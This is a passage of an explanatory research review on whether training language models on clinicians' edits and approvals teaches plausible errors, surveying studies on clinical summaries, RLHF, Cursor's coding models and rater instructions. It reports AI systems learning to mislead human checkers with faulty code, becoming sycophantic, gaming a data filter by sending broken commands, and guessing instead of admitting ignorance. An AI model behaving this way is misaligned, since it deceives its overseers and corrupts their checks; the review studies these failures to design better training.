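where α rises if too many reviewed responses turn out to need no change, and β (unrelated to the β in DPO) rises when the reviewing budget is tight. Their algorithm learns η from the responses it has already sent for review. On four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, it let fewer wrong answers go unreviewed than a large language model that chose the responses itself.

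In these tests, the editor never missed an error, because the labels came from questions with known answers. The theory also assumes that any response the editor confirms is correct. With real editors, η would measure how often people change responses, which can be much lower than how often the responses are wrong.

Suppose two drafts each have a 50% chance of containing an error, an unsupported addition in one and a wrongly expanded abbreviation in the other. At the correction rates from the children's emergency trial, editors would change the first about 41% of the time and the second about 14%. With a threshold of 30%, the system would send only the first for review and stop collecting evidence about the second kind of draft, where people most need help.

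Mirrokni and colleagues leave open whether the corrections their method finds would improve a model. They also suggest that training on confirmed responses could reinforce what a model already does well. If editors missed errors in those responses, the training would reinforce the errors too.

### Why edits may still be better than choices

Jeong and colleagues describe expert edits as, in theory, ideal supervision, because they show where a draft fell short of what a clinician would accept. A choice between two drafts gives much less detail. If an editor picks a complete draft with a wrong dose (750 instead of 500) over an accurate but incomplete one, training on that choice favours everything in the chosen draft, including the dose. If the editor then corrects the chosen draft, the log contains the original and corrected versions, which differ only in what the editor changed. Training on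 that pair teaches the model that 500 is right and 750 is wrong, provided the editor caught the error. If the editor missed it, both versions contain the same dose and the model learns nothing about it, which is still better than learning to favour the wrong dose.

Signed texts should also contain fewer errors than drafts, as long as editors fix more errors than they introduce. The AI drafts in the emergency trial contained 44 errors of the two kinds, and 20 remained after editing. A model that imitated the edited papers would therefore have had better examples than its own drafts. But wrongly expanded abbreviations made up half of the errors before editing and four-fifths afterward. A model trained on such texts might make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them would be the kind editors miss.

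Imitation has another weakness, which *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) identifies in machine translation. Training a system to imitate corrected translations also made it more likely to produce the faulty originals, although they weren't in its training data. This is probably because the two versions share most of their words. Training on pairs of originals and corrections widened the gap in likelihood between them, which is a good reason to keep the drafts as well as the signed texts.

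The argument that edits are trustworthy because users need the result is most convincing for Misra and colleagues' own example of a writing assistant, where the person who corrects an email also sends it and deals with the reply. A doctor has a stake in a note too, but the patient and the next doctor bear much of the harm from a missed error. The edits reliably show what the doctor wanted to change in the time available, but the next reader may have needed more changes.

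## Have models trained on this kind of feedback become less accurate?

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on working editors' edits or approvals and then checked its new drafts against the source. In the closest study, Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated edits, and the models' hospital summaries became more complete but less faithful to the patients' records. However, the summaries became less faithful because the simulated editor had added facts from outside those records, not because it had missed errors.

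The other evidence is mixed and less direct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model to pass a quick check made its faulty programs harder for people to spot. But when Cursor trained a coding model on its users' behaviour, the model began to avoid risky edits, because its reward had no penalty for code it didn't write.

### Simulated edits of hospital summaries

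Jeong and colleagues worked with the hospital course, the kind of text that the NYU residents edited. They took 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, and had three small open models draft a hospital course from the notes on file before discharge. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then edited each draft to match the hospital course that the patient's own doctor had written, first in content and then in style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable. Each model then learned to imitate the edited versions of its own drafts.

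| Before and after training on the edits | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match with the medical terms in the doctor's version (0 to 1) | 0.229 → 0.359 | 0.253 → 0.380 | 0.290 → 0.363 |
| Accuracy, judged against the earlier notes (1 to 5) | 2.32 → 2.14 | 3.39 → 1.94 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten admissions. For eight, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the notes than the trained model's.

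The drafts became more complete and less accurate, as the concern about edit-and-approve workflows predicts, but for a different reason. The doctors' own summaries contained facts that weren't in the notes, perhaps from a conversation that nobody wrote down. When the simulated editor copied those facts into the drafts, the models learned to write such details without a basis. Training directly on the doctors' summaries had a similar effect, so the problem doesn't depend on anyone editing a draft. The simulated editor could also check drafts against the doctor's version, so it was much less likely than a hurried doctor to miss an error.

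The researchers then had GPT-5.5 mark each edit as supported or unsupported by the earlier notes, and they undid the unsupported ones before training. The marks matched clinicians' judgements for only 78% of 150 edits to Gemma's drafts, but the models still kept much of their gain in coverage with little or no loss of support in the notes. In nine of the ten admissions, the nurse practitioners judged the new summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's. Support improved steadily as the researchers undid more of the unsupported edits, which is good evidence that those edits had caused the loss of support.

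With this filter, the average length of Qwen's summaries rose from 109 words to 220, so a model can learn from edits to write fuller drafts without making them less accurate. But the filter examines only what the editor changed, so it can't remove errors the editor missed, such as a wrong dose.

An unsupported statement may still be true. MIMIC-III may lack some notes that the doctors had, so some "unsupported" facts may have been recorded elsewhere. But if a model isn't given those notes, any such fact it writes is still a guess.

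### Real edits, scored against edited notes

These models' loss of accuracy showed up only when the researchers checked the summaries' claims against the earlier notes. Comparing the summaries only with the doctors' versions would have missed it, because coverage rose and the share of claims that matched the doctor's version stayed about the same.

This limits what can be learned from the main experiment with real edits. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used 215 notes from ten physicians who recorded their visits with a mobile app. Doctors and scribes had corrected the AI drafts as part of their normal work, with no special instructions. The researchers divided 70 of these notes into 1,279 short passages for training and kept the rest for evaluation.

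Their training method, SALT, lines up each draft with its edited version and treats the words differently according to what the editor did:

- It lowers the probability of words that the editor deleted or replaced.
- It raises the probability of words that the editor added.
- It also raises the probability of words that the editor left alone.

The last rule matters when an editor misses an error. With DPO, a model learns almost nothing from the wrong Keppra dose that the editor overlooked. SALT treats the unchanged dose as confirmed and, like imitation, makes the model more likely to write it. This assumes that editors agree with whatever they leave unchanged, but the doctors in Biro's experiment missed about two-thirds of the planted errors.

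Yao and colleagues report that SALT improved the summaries and did better than DPO on human edits. Their main scores measure how closely a new summary's words and medical terms match those in a reference, which for these notes was the edited version. If the doctor had missed a wrong dose, a summary that repeated it would score higher than one that gave the right dose. They also had GPT-4 rank summaries, but gave it the reference alongside the conversation. For privacy reasons, no humans rated the summaries from this dataset.

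The model therefore moved closer to what editors approve. It may well have become more accurate too, since the editors corrected real mistakes. In one example, the draft said only "chest pain" for a patient who had none, and the editor changed it to "Denies chest pain". But these scores can't show whether the model gained accuracy from such corrections or lost it because of errors the editors missed.

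### Programs that pass a quick check

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy independently, but their raters judged outputs without editing them. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and a student had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write and run their own tests. Thirty-five people rated the reading answers and ten students rated the programs, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

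The researchers trained the reading model with reward models that imitate human judgements. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for the programming model, so they looked at how students checked code. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers then rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

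After training, the models were hardly more often correct, but people approved their outputs more often:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

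For programs, the last row means the detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less checking doesn't explain the drop. But the trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so the students had trouble following the code and relied on their tests. In one case, a faulty program from the trained model passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

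When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak check caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

#### A challenge to the reading results

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious flaws in the reading task, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Because the model in training usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the model could learn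 little except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues fixed these flaws for the version with the general reward model. They also switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the version with the task-specific reward.

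Wen and colleagues replied in the longer version of the critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage to simulate people who have no time to check a long source. Their original paper mentions neither choice, and the critics are right that a developer would normally avoid both, so the reading results are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF.

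Still, the reply describes a real risk in an edit-and-approve workflow. Doctors who sign a note without going back to the recording may be little better able to check details they don't remember than a reward model without the passage.

The programming results have held up better. The critics found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Still, they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. No one seems to have repeated the experiment without these flaws, so the rise from 31.3% to 45.7% is plausible but uncertain.

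Even if the experiment's result is right, it covers only part of the concern about editing. Students who rejected a program didn't have to repair it, and nobody had to choose between an incomplete program and a faulty one. The experiment suggests that training against a weak check can lower the detection rate, but it provides no evidence that a model learns to fill gaps with guesses.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern in conversation. After RLHF, the share of responses with the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a benchmark called Marketplace, unverified claims, empty rhetoric and technically true but misleading statements also became more common. The evaluators rated responses but didn't edit them.

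### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Approval from ordinary users has also changed a model used by millions of people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes involved memory and fresher data, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown.

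OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. A hospital could make the same mistake if it judged a new scribe by how many notes doctors signed unchanged.

Sycophancy differs from factual error, and OpenAI published no figures on accuracy. These users also rated replies without having to correct them. The episode is more useful as evidence of how reward signals combine. The earlier model had also learned from human judgements, but another signal had limited its sycophancy until OpenAI changed the balance between signals. Edits might likewise do little harm as a small part of a scribe's training, but much more if the developer gave them greater weight.

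### When missing code costs nothing

Cursor's products come closer to an edit-and-approve workflow, because programmers keep, change or discard the code the models propose. The company has published unusually specific accounts of how it trains on this behaviour.

One of its models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it shows no suggestion. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

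0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The new model had mostly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected.

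Composer, Cursor's model for larger tasks, learned a more extreme version of this caution. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits to users' code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the team noticed the editing rate falling and changed the reward, which would otherwise have made the rate collapse.

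This is the opposite of what people fear from edit-and-approve workflows. Composer learned to leave work undone, not to fill gaps with guesses. The difference comes from the penalty for omissions. Suppose Tab's reward also charged m whenever the model showed nothing and the programmer had to write the change alone. Showing a suggestion would then be worthwhile whenever

p > 0.25 − m

If the penalty for suggesting nothing, m, is 0.1, the chance of acceptance needed to justify a suggestion falls from 25% to 15%. If m is 0.25 or more, the model should always suggest something. A reward based on how much doctors edit includes a similar penalty, because doctors have to type whatever the scribe leaves out.

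Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor filtered its training examples. The model sends commands to read files or run programs as it works, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which a command was invalid. Composer then began sending broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken commands as bad examples. A scribe's developer could create the same kind of problem when filtering edit logs, by discarding notes that doctors had rewritten from scratch as too different from the draft to be useful.

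In Cursor's tests with users, edits from a newly trained version of Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code than edits from the earlier version, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But an edit can also stay because nobody has noticed a bug in it. Cursor runs each new version through a set of standard tests to catch serious regressions before release. It hasn't published a figure for how the training changed the share of correct code, so the results don't show whether hidden errors became more or less common.

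### Scores that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state plausible falsehoods partly because the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so the incentive affects what they release.

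The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

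Kalai and colleagues also show how to reverse the incentive. If "I don't know" earns a credit of t, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. They tested this on four leading models of the time, using a safeguard that has the model answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered ordinary accuracy scores, so a developer who went by those scores would have rejected it. When each question stated the credit for declining, the models scored higher with the safeguard than without it.

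The experiment involved no model training and no editors. It shows that a scoring rule can make a less reliable system look better, but not that training on edits does so. The paper also lists RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucination, so training on human feedback evidently doesn't have to make models less accurate.

Their analysis does help with editing, after one change. Their grader knows the right answer, while an editor catches only some of the wrong ones. Suppose a scribe earns 1 for an item that the editor accepts, 0 for one that the editor corrects, and t for a marked gap. If the model's guess is wrong with probability q and editors catch a share d of wrong guesses, the guess earns 1 − q·d on average. It therefore pays better than the marked gap when

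q < (1 − t) / d

If t, the credit for a marked gap, is 0.75, a model facing a perfect editor scores better on average by guessing only when the guess is less than 25% likely to be wrong. If editors catch 30% of errors, that threshold rises to 83%, and if they catch less than a quarter, guessing is always better. To bring the threshold back to 25% when editors catch 30% of errors, t would have to rise to 0.925, nearly the credit for a correct item. Giving models some credit for admitting ignorance may therefore not be enough if editors miss most errors.

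### Edits that target facts

Training on edits can also make a model more accurate. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as simulated experts to edit summaries of hospital records, and made training pairs in two ways. In one, the simulated expert added plausible false information to a doctor's summary or removed important facts from it, and the damaged version became the rejected text. In the other, it improved the facts in a weak model's summary, and the result became the chosen text.

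They then trained two older models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, on these pairs. Factuality scores improved in every case:

| | DPO | SALT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | +2.93% | +4.64% |
| Llama 2 | +1.35% | +2.04% |

In a separate comparison, human evaluators preferred the best model's summaries for factuality 78% of the time.

These results are compatible with those of Jeong and colleagues because the edits had different purposes. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, the two texts in a pair differed mainly in facts that someone could check against the record, so the models learned those differences. Many of the hospital edits that Jeong and colleagues simulated added facts that weren't in the record. Real editors make both kinds of change, along with changes for style, billing and legal protection, so the effect of training on their work should depend on the mix.

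The improvements are small and were measured on only 128 test records. The researchers also count adding an important missing fact as an improvement in factuality, so some of the gain may be in completeness. One doctor and two medical students reviewed ten outputs from GPT-4, which simulated the expert editor. When GPT-4 was instructed to improve a summary's factuality, they judged that about 52% of its additions did so but only 12% of its deletions, so it was apparently better at adding missing facts than at removing errors.

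More recent work keeps the idea but uses a detector to find the errors. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a system that flags hallucinations in a model's summary and revises it to remove them. It then uses the original as the rejected text and the revision as the chosen one. This approach doesn't depend on a busy editor noticing errors, but any that the detector misses can remain in the chosen text.

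### When would training reinforce plausible errors?

Missed errors alone aren't enough to make a model's later drafts less accurate, since the approved texts can still be better than the model's own drafts. For training to favour plausible errors over honest gaps, several conditions have to hold together:

- The model is sometimes unsure and can either guess or leave a gap.
- Editors miss its wrong guesses often enough that a guess costs them less work than a gap.
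- The reward counts that work, so the model loses more for the gap than for the guess. Composer's original reward didn't meet this condition, and the model did less as a result.
- Editors miss the same kinds of error repeatedly. If they missed errors at random, the corrections of other editors would still teach the model to avoid each kind.
- Nothing else in the training checks drafts against the source strongly enough to outweigh the editors' signal.

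The training method also matters. Rewarding drafts that receive little editing, or training on choices between two whole drafts, can directly favour the wrong guess. SALT and imitation reinforce it only once it is in an approved text.

Clinical scribes probably meet the first two conditions for some details, such as a plan that is hard to hear on the recording. The emergency trial suggests they also meet the fourth, since doctors missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations but few of the unsupported additions. Companies haven't disclosed whether their training meets the third and fifth. Coding models do better on the fifth because developers can run their programs, but Wen and colleagues' results suggest that two easy tests are not enough.

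A version of Jeong and colleagues' experiment could test all of this without private data. The simulated editor would fill every gap from the record but overlook certain kinds of error at the rates researchers have measured in doctors. One model would learn from how much the editor changed each draft, and another from the same drafts after a complete check. If the first model made more of the overlooked kinds of error on new records, that would be direct evidence that training on an editor's work can reinforce the mistakes the editor misses.

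## Can rater instructions correct the preference?

Rater instructions can probably correct part of the preference. In an experiment with university students, having to write a reason for each decision cut acceptance of flawed AI suggestions from 65% to 41%. But no published study seems to have tested an instruction on people who expect to edit the drafts they are judging. Raters who lack the knowledge or time to check a claim will also miss errors, however good their instructions are.

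### What OpenAI asked its raters to value

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, using people's comparisons of its answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI told the roughly 40 contractors who made those comparisons to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data. When they judged the finished models, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

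The researchers introduced this difference because a model that puts truthfulness and harmlessness first sometimes has to refuse a request, and they hadn't settled when it should. They worried that it would learn to refuse innocuous requests too, and they expected the right balance to vary between applications.

The instructions for the final evaluations include a rule for trade-offs. Raters should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They should choose the more helpful one only if it meets three conditions:

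- It is much more helpful.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task isn't in a high-stakes domain, such as medical or legal advice.

Under this rule, the accurate note should beat the note with the wrong Keppra dose by a wide margin, because a wrong dose is a serious fault in a medical text. But under the rule for training data, a rater could reasonably pick the note with the wrong dose because it covers everything. A developer could therefore collect the preference that people fear from edit-and-approve workflows even if raters don't edit anything.

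Under the evaluation rule, raters also judge from the reader's point of view. If two answers are wrong in different ways, raters should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user. In borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant. The published excerpt doesn't mention how easy an answer would be to fix.

Although InstructGPT was trained on ratings that put helpfulness first, raters found that it made up facts less often than GPT-3, the model it started from, on tasks such as summarisation. But the researchers didn't train a second model on ratings that put truthfulness first, so it is unclear how much putting helpfulness first reduced accuracy.

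OpenAI's more recent guidance puts accuracy first by default, at least for its models. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, asks them to present information clearly, "focusing on factual accuracy and reliability" (OpenAI, 2025). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow the document. Neither text shows what OpenAI now tells its raters, who could still reward something else.

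### The same summaries, judged by different questions

Asking a different question about the same two texts can reverse which one is preferred. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), Dua, Wolff and colleagues had Llama 3.3, a general-purpose language model, and Med42, a medical one, each write discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. Another language model then compared the two summaries for each admission on five criteria, without knowing which model had written which.

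In the table, an omission is a fact that appears in the doctor's own summary but not in the model's. An addition is the reverse. Each number is a count of admissions.

| Criterion | Llama better | Med42 better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer omissions of facts that the record supports | 48 | 98 | 54 |
| Fewer omissions of facts without support in the record | 41 | 53 | 106 |
| Fewer additions that the record supports | 159 | 21 | 20 |
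| Fewer additions without support in the record | 135 | 61 | 4 |
| Overall clinical quality | 77 | 86 | 37 |

For 135 admissions, the judge had a clear preference on both omissions and additions of supported facts. In 102 of these (76%), it preferred one model on omissions and the other on additions.

The record supports the additions in that figure, so they aren't errors. Unsupported additions are closer to plausible errors, but Dua and colleagues don't report how often the preference reversed for them. The totals still point the same way, with Med42 ahead on supported omissions and Llama ahead on unsupported additions.

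Length probably explains much of the reversal. Med42's summaries contained more facts (11,900, compared with 10,417), so they tended to leave out less and add more. This is much like the conflict between completeness and accuracy in a draft. Answers to the question about overall quality split 86 to 77, which could easily be chance, so they didn't reveal the conflict.

The result matters to developers who use AI judges to produce preference data, since changing the question could give them nearly opposite data. It is weaker evidence about people, because a person who likes a summary may carry that impression from one question to the next, which would make the wording matter less. Dua and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory and don't treat it as clinical validation.

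Fox and colleagues found that AI judges can also be bad at noticing omissions. Here, though, a separate count of facts was consistent with the judge's assessment. Llama left out 4,210 of the 6,301 supported facts in the doctors' summaries, and Med42 left out 3,601.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Translation researchers have tried replacing general scores with lists of errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professional translators to highlight the errors in each passage and label them by category, such as accuracy or style, and by severity. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse.

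These weights avoid a weakness of edit cost, which counted a wrong dose one-twelfth as much as a missing 12-word plan. Here, each would be a major accuracy error with a 5-point penalty. A clinical version might need a higher level for dangerous errors. The general framework has a "critical" level, but the researchers dropped it because its meaning depends so much on context.

Applying the method to news translations from a 2020 competition changed the rankings considerably. One human translation from Chinese into English came last of nine when crowd workers rated it for the competition, but second of ten when professionals marked errors. An English-German human translation that deliberately paraphrased the text rose from tenth to third.

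The raters had changed as well as the method, so either could explain the new ranking. When other professionals scored each passage from 0 to 6, their ranking mostly matched the one from error marking. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked the Chinese-English human translation seventh. Expertise therefore seems to explain much of the change.

The rating method still mattered for single passages, where the professionals' simple scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the error-based scores. Averaging over a thousand passages hides such disagreements. Preference data consists of judgments of individual texts, so these disagreements could matter more in training than in a competition.

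Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, removed the difference in expertise by having the same three professional translators rate each passage in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking anything. All three methods gave the same ranking for all five pairs of Chinese-English systems. For English-German, only one pair changed order, and that difference could have been due to chance.

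On single passages, side-by-side error marking and a plain choice gave the same result about 63% of the time, counting ties. Some of the disagreement is noise, because the translators often disagreed with each other under all three methods.

Translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations together. For errors that appeared in both translations of a Chinese text, consistency rose from 27% to 68%. They also found more major accuracy errors in the Chinese-English texts, and a review of 50 passages from one system showed that they had missed many of these when they saw one translation at a time. A rater comparing two clinical notes might likewise notice that the doses differ and check the recording, but the comparison wouldn't help if both notes had the same wrong dose.

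For expert raters, error marking may not change which system wins. But it records what was wrong with each text, so a developer can weight a wrong dose more heavily than an awkward phrase. Song and colleagues estimate that simply choosing between translations costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

### Writing a reason before accepting

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a simple requirement on students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, suggested eight revisions. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be flawed:

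- One offered a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references.
- One recommended an irrelevant source of data.
- One interpreted possible results illogically.
- One recommended a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to groups. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The second group accepted far fewer of the flawed suggestions (41% versus 65%) and about as many of the sound ones (86% versus 81%).

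Making people decide on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help by itself. In the group that gave no reasons, 31% of students accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% in a third group that could accept everything at once. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight.

Most of the reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions had little substance. The most common was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". For the irrelevant data source, ten reasons were vague and ten others were based on the belief that more data would strengthen the analysis. One student wrote "extra evidence always nice" about the invented theory. For the unsuitable structure, seven students repeated the AI's claim that it would improve the text's flow or readability.

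This looks like a preference for fuller texts, but a wish to save editing effort can't easily explain it. The AI made the revisions that students accepted, so adding the theory took the students no more work than leaving it out. Telling raters only to ignore editing effort would not change this preference.

Some students also rejected the invented theory for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted or was irrelevant to their argument, and they might have accepted an invented theory that supported it. A developer who recorded only the decisions could not tell the two groups apart.

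The experiment can't show whether giving reasons helped or just taking more time. Among students who gave no reasons, those who accepted everything took a median of 53 seconds and the others took 121. Among students who gave reasons, the medians were 123 and 297 seconds. Being asked for reasons may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad, but Tao and colleagues point out that general suspicion should have reduced acceptance of the sound suggestions too, and it didn't.

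The exact percentages won't apply to doctors, because half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. The benefit might also fade with repetition. Some students already gave the same short reason for several suggestions, and a doctor who had to justify every signature could soon start typing "looks fine" on every note.

### A sample instruction

The instruction below is this reference's own proposal. It draws on the studies above, but nobody has tested it. It is for raters who compare two drafts of the same document and have the source in front of them.

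| Instruction to the rater | Fault it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Judge each draft as if someone who wasn't there will use it exactly as written. | Raters favour a draft because it would be easy to fix. |
| Before you compare the drafts, check five claims in each against the source: the three that would do most harm if wrong, and two that the software picks at random. Copy the words that support each claim. | Raters miss plausible errors because the text reads well. |
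| Score each draft for accuracy before you say which you prefer overall. | Thoroughness or good organisation hides a loss of accuracy. |
| If the source doesn't settle a point, rank a marked gap above an unsupported claim. If the source does settle it, count the gap as a fault. | Guessing earns more than admitting a gap. |
| Record separately how long each draft would take to edit, and don't let this change your other answers. | Editing effort gets mixed into the judgement of quality. |
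| If you can't tell whether a claim is true, choose "could not verify". | Raters have to guess, and their guesses look like knowledge. |

Checking a few claims at random would find few errors. If one of a note's 40 claims is wrong, five random checks would find it 12.5% of the time. If three are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 34%. Checking the riskiest claims instead raises the chance of finding the errors that matter most. Suppose ten of the 40 claims are doses, diagnoses and warnings, and one of those is wrong. Three random checks among the ten would find it 30% of the time, compared with 7.5% for three among all 40.

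The two random checks ensure that raters sometimes look at minor claims. If they never did, training would put no pressure on the model to get those claims right. Random checks also let a developer estimate the overall error rate across many notes.

Requiring raters to copy the words that support a claim makes it harder for them to approve the claim just because it sounds reasonable. Dua and colleagues likewise required the AI model that checked their summaries to quote the exact passage whenever it called a fact supported.

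A separate accuracy score isn't enough, because the clinicians who scored Suki's AI notes lower for accuracy still preferred them more often. The instruction therefore also includes a rule for ranking an unsupported claim against a marked gap.

The developer also has to keep the scores separate. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), for example, uses an AI judge of fluency whose prompt forbids it to penalise false or unsupported claims. That makes sense if something else measures accuracy, but training a model on the fluency score alone would not discourage it from making false claims.

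Together, the checking rule and the ranking rule discourage guessing more than either does alone. In the scoring example adapted from Kalai and colleagues, editors caught only 30% of wrong guesses and a marked gap received a credit of 0.75, so guessing scored better on average unless the guess was more than 83% likely to be wrong. If better checking raised the detection rate to 80%, that limit would fall to 31%. Also raising the credit for a gap to 0.87 would lower it to about 16%.

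That is close to the right limit for someone who uses the note unedited. In the invented follow-up plan example, a wrong plan did six times as much harm as a missing one, so a guess is worth having only if it is less than 17% likely to be wrong. The best credit for leaving a gap would be different for a drug allergy.

Editing time stays in the record because a hospital has good reason to want drafts that save its doctors work. If two drafts are equally accurate and complete, the developer can reward the one that is quicker to edit. The developer could also use the times to check whether raters still favour easy-to-edit drafts after being instructed not to.

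A developer shouldn't count "could not verify" as a pass, which would reward guesses that nobody can check, or as a failure, which would punish correct details that are missing from the source. If raters give this answer more often after a round of training, the model may have begun to write claims that are harder to check.

### What an instruction can't supply

A rater told to check a claim still has to recognise an error. Many of the students who spotted the invented theory knew something about theories of learning or tried to verify the reference. Tao and colleagues worry that asking for reasons will mostly help people who are well prepared. Similarly, someone who has never heard of a drug may not notice that the recording and the draft name different drugs with similar spellings.

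Checking also takes time. At 2.1 minutes per claim, the figure calculated earlier for a follow-up plan, checking five claims in each of two notes would take 21 minutes. Spending half a minute per claim would cut this to 5 minutes but catch less than half as many errors. A company can pay raters to spend 21 minutes on a pair of notes, but a doctor between patients doesn't have that long. The instruction is therefore better suited to a sample of drafts that the company sets aside for training than to every note a doctor signs.

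Editors may find it hard to rate a draft as though nobody will edit it when they are about to correct it themselves, and a draft that is easy to correct does save them time. Collecting the scores before editing starts, or from a colleague who won't do the editing, might help. Some of the remaining errors may call for changes to the editing process, such as software that highlights doubtful passages.

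Stricter instructions can also penalise useful detail. Dua and colleagues found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of the facts in doctors' own discharge summaries. Missing notes don't explain this, because the share was lower (14.3%) for the 114 admissions where the model received all eligible notes. The evidence didn't include structured laboratory results or medication orders, and doctors also add decisions they make on the day of discharge.

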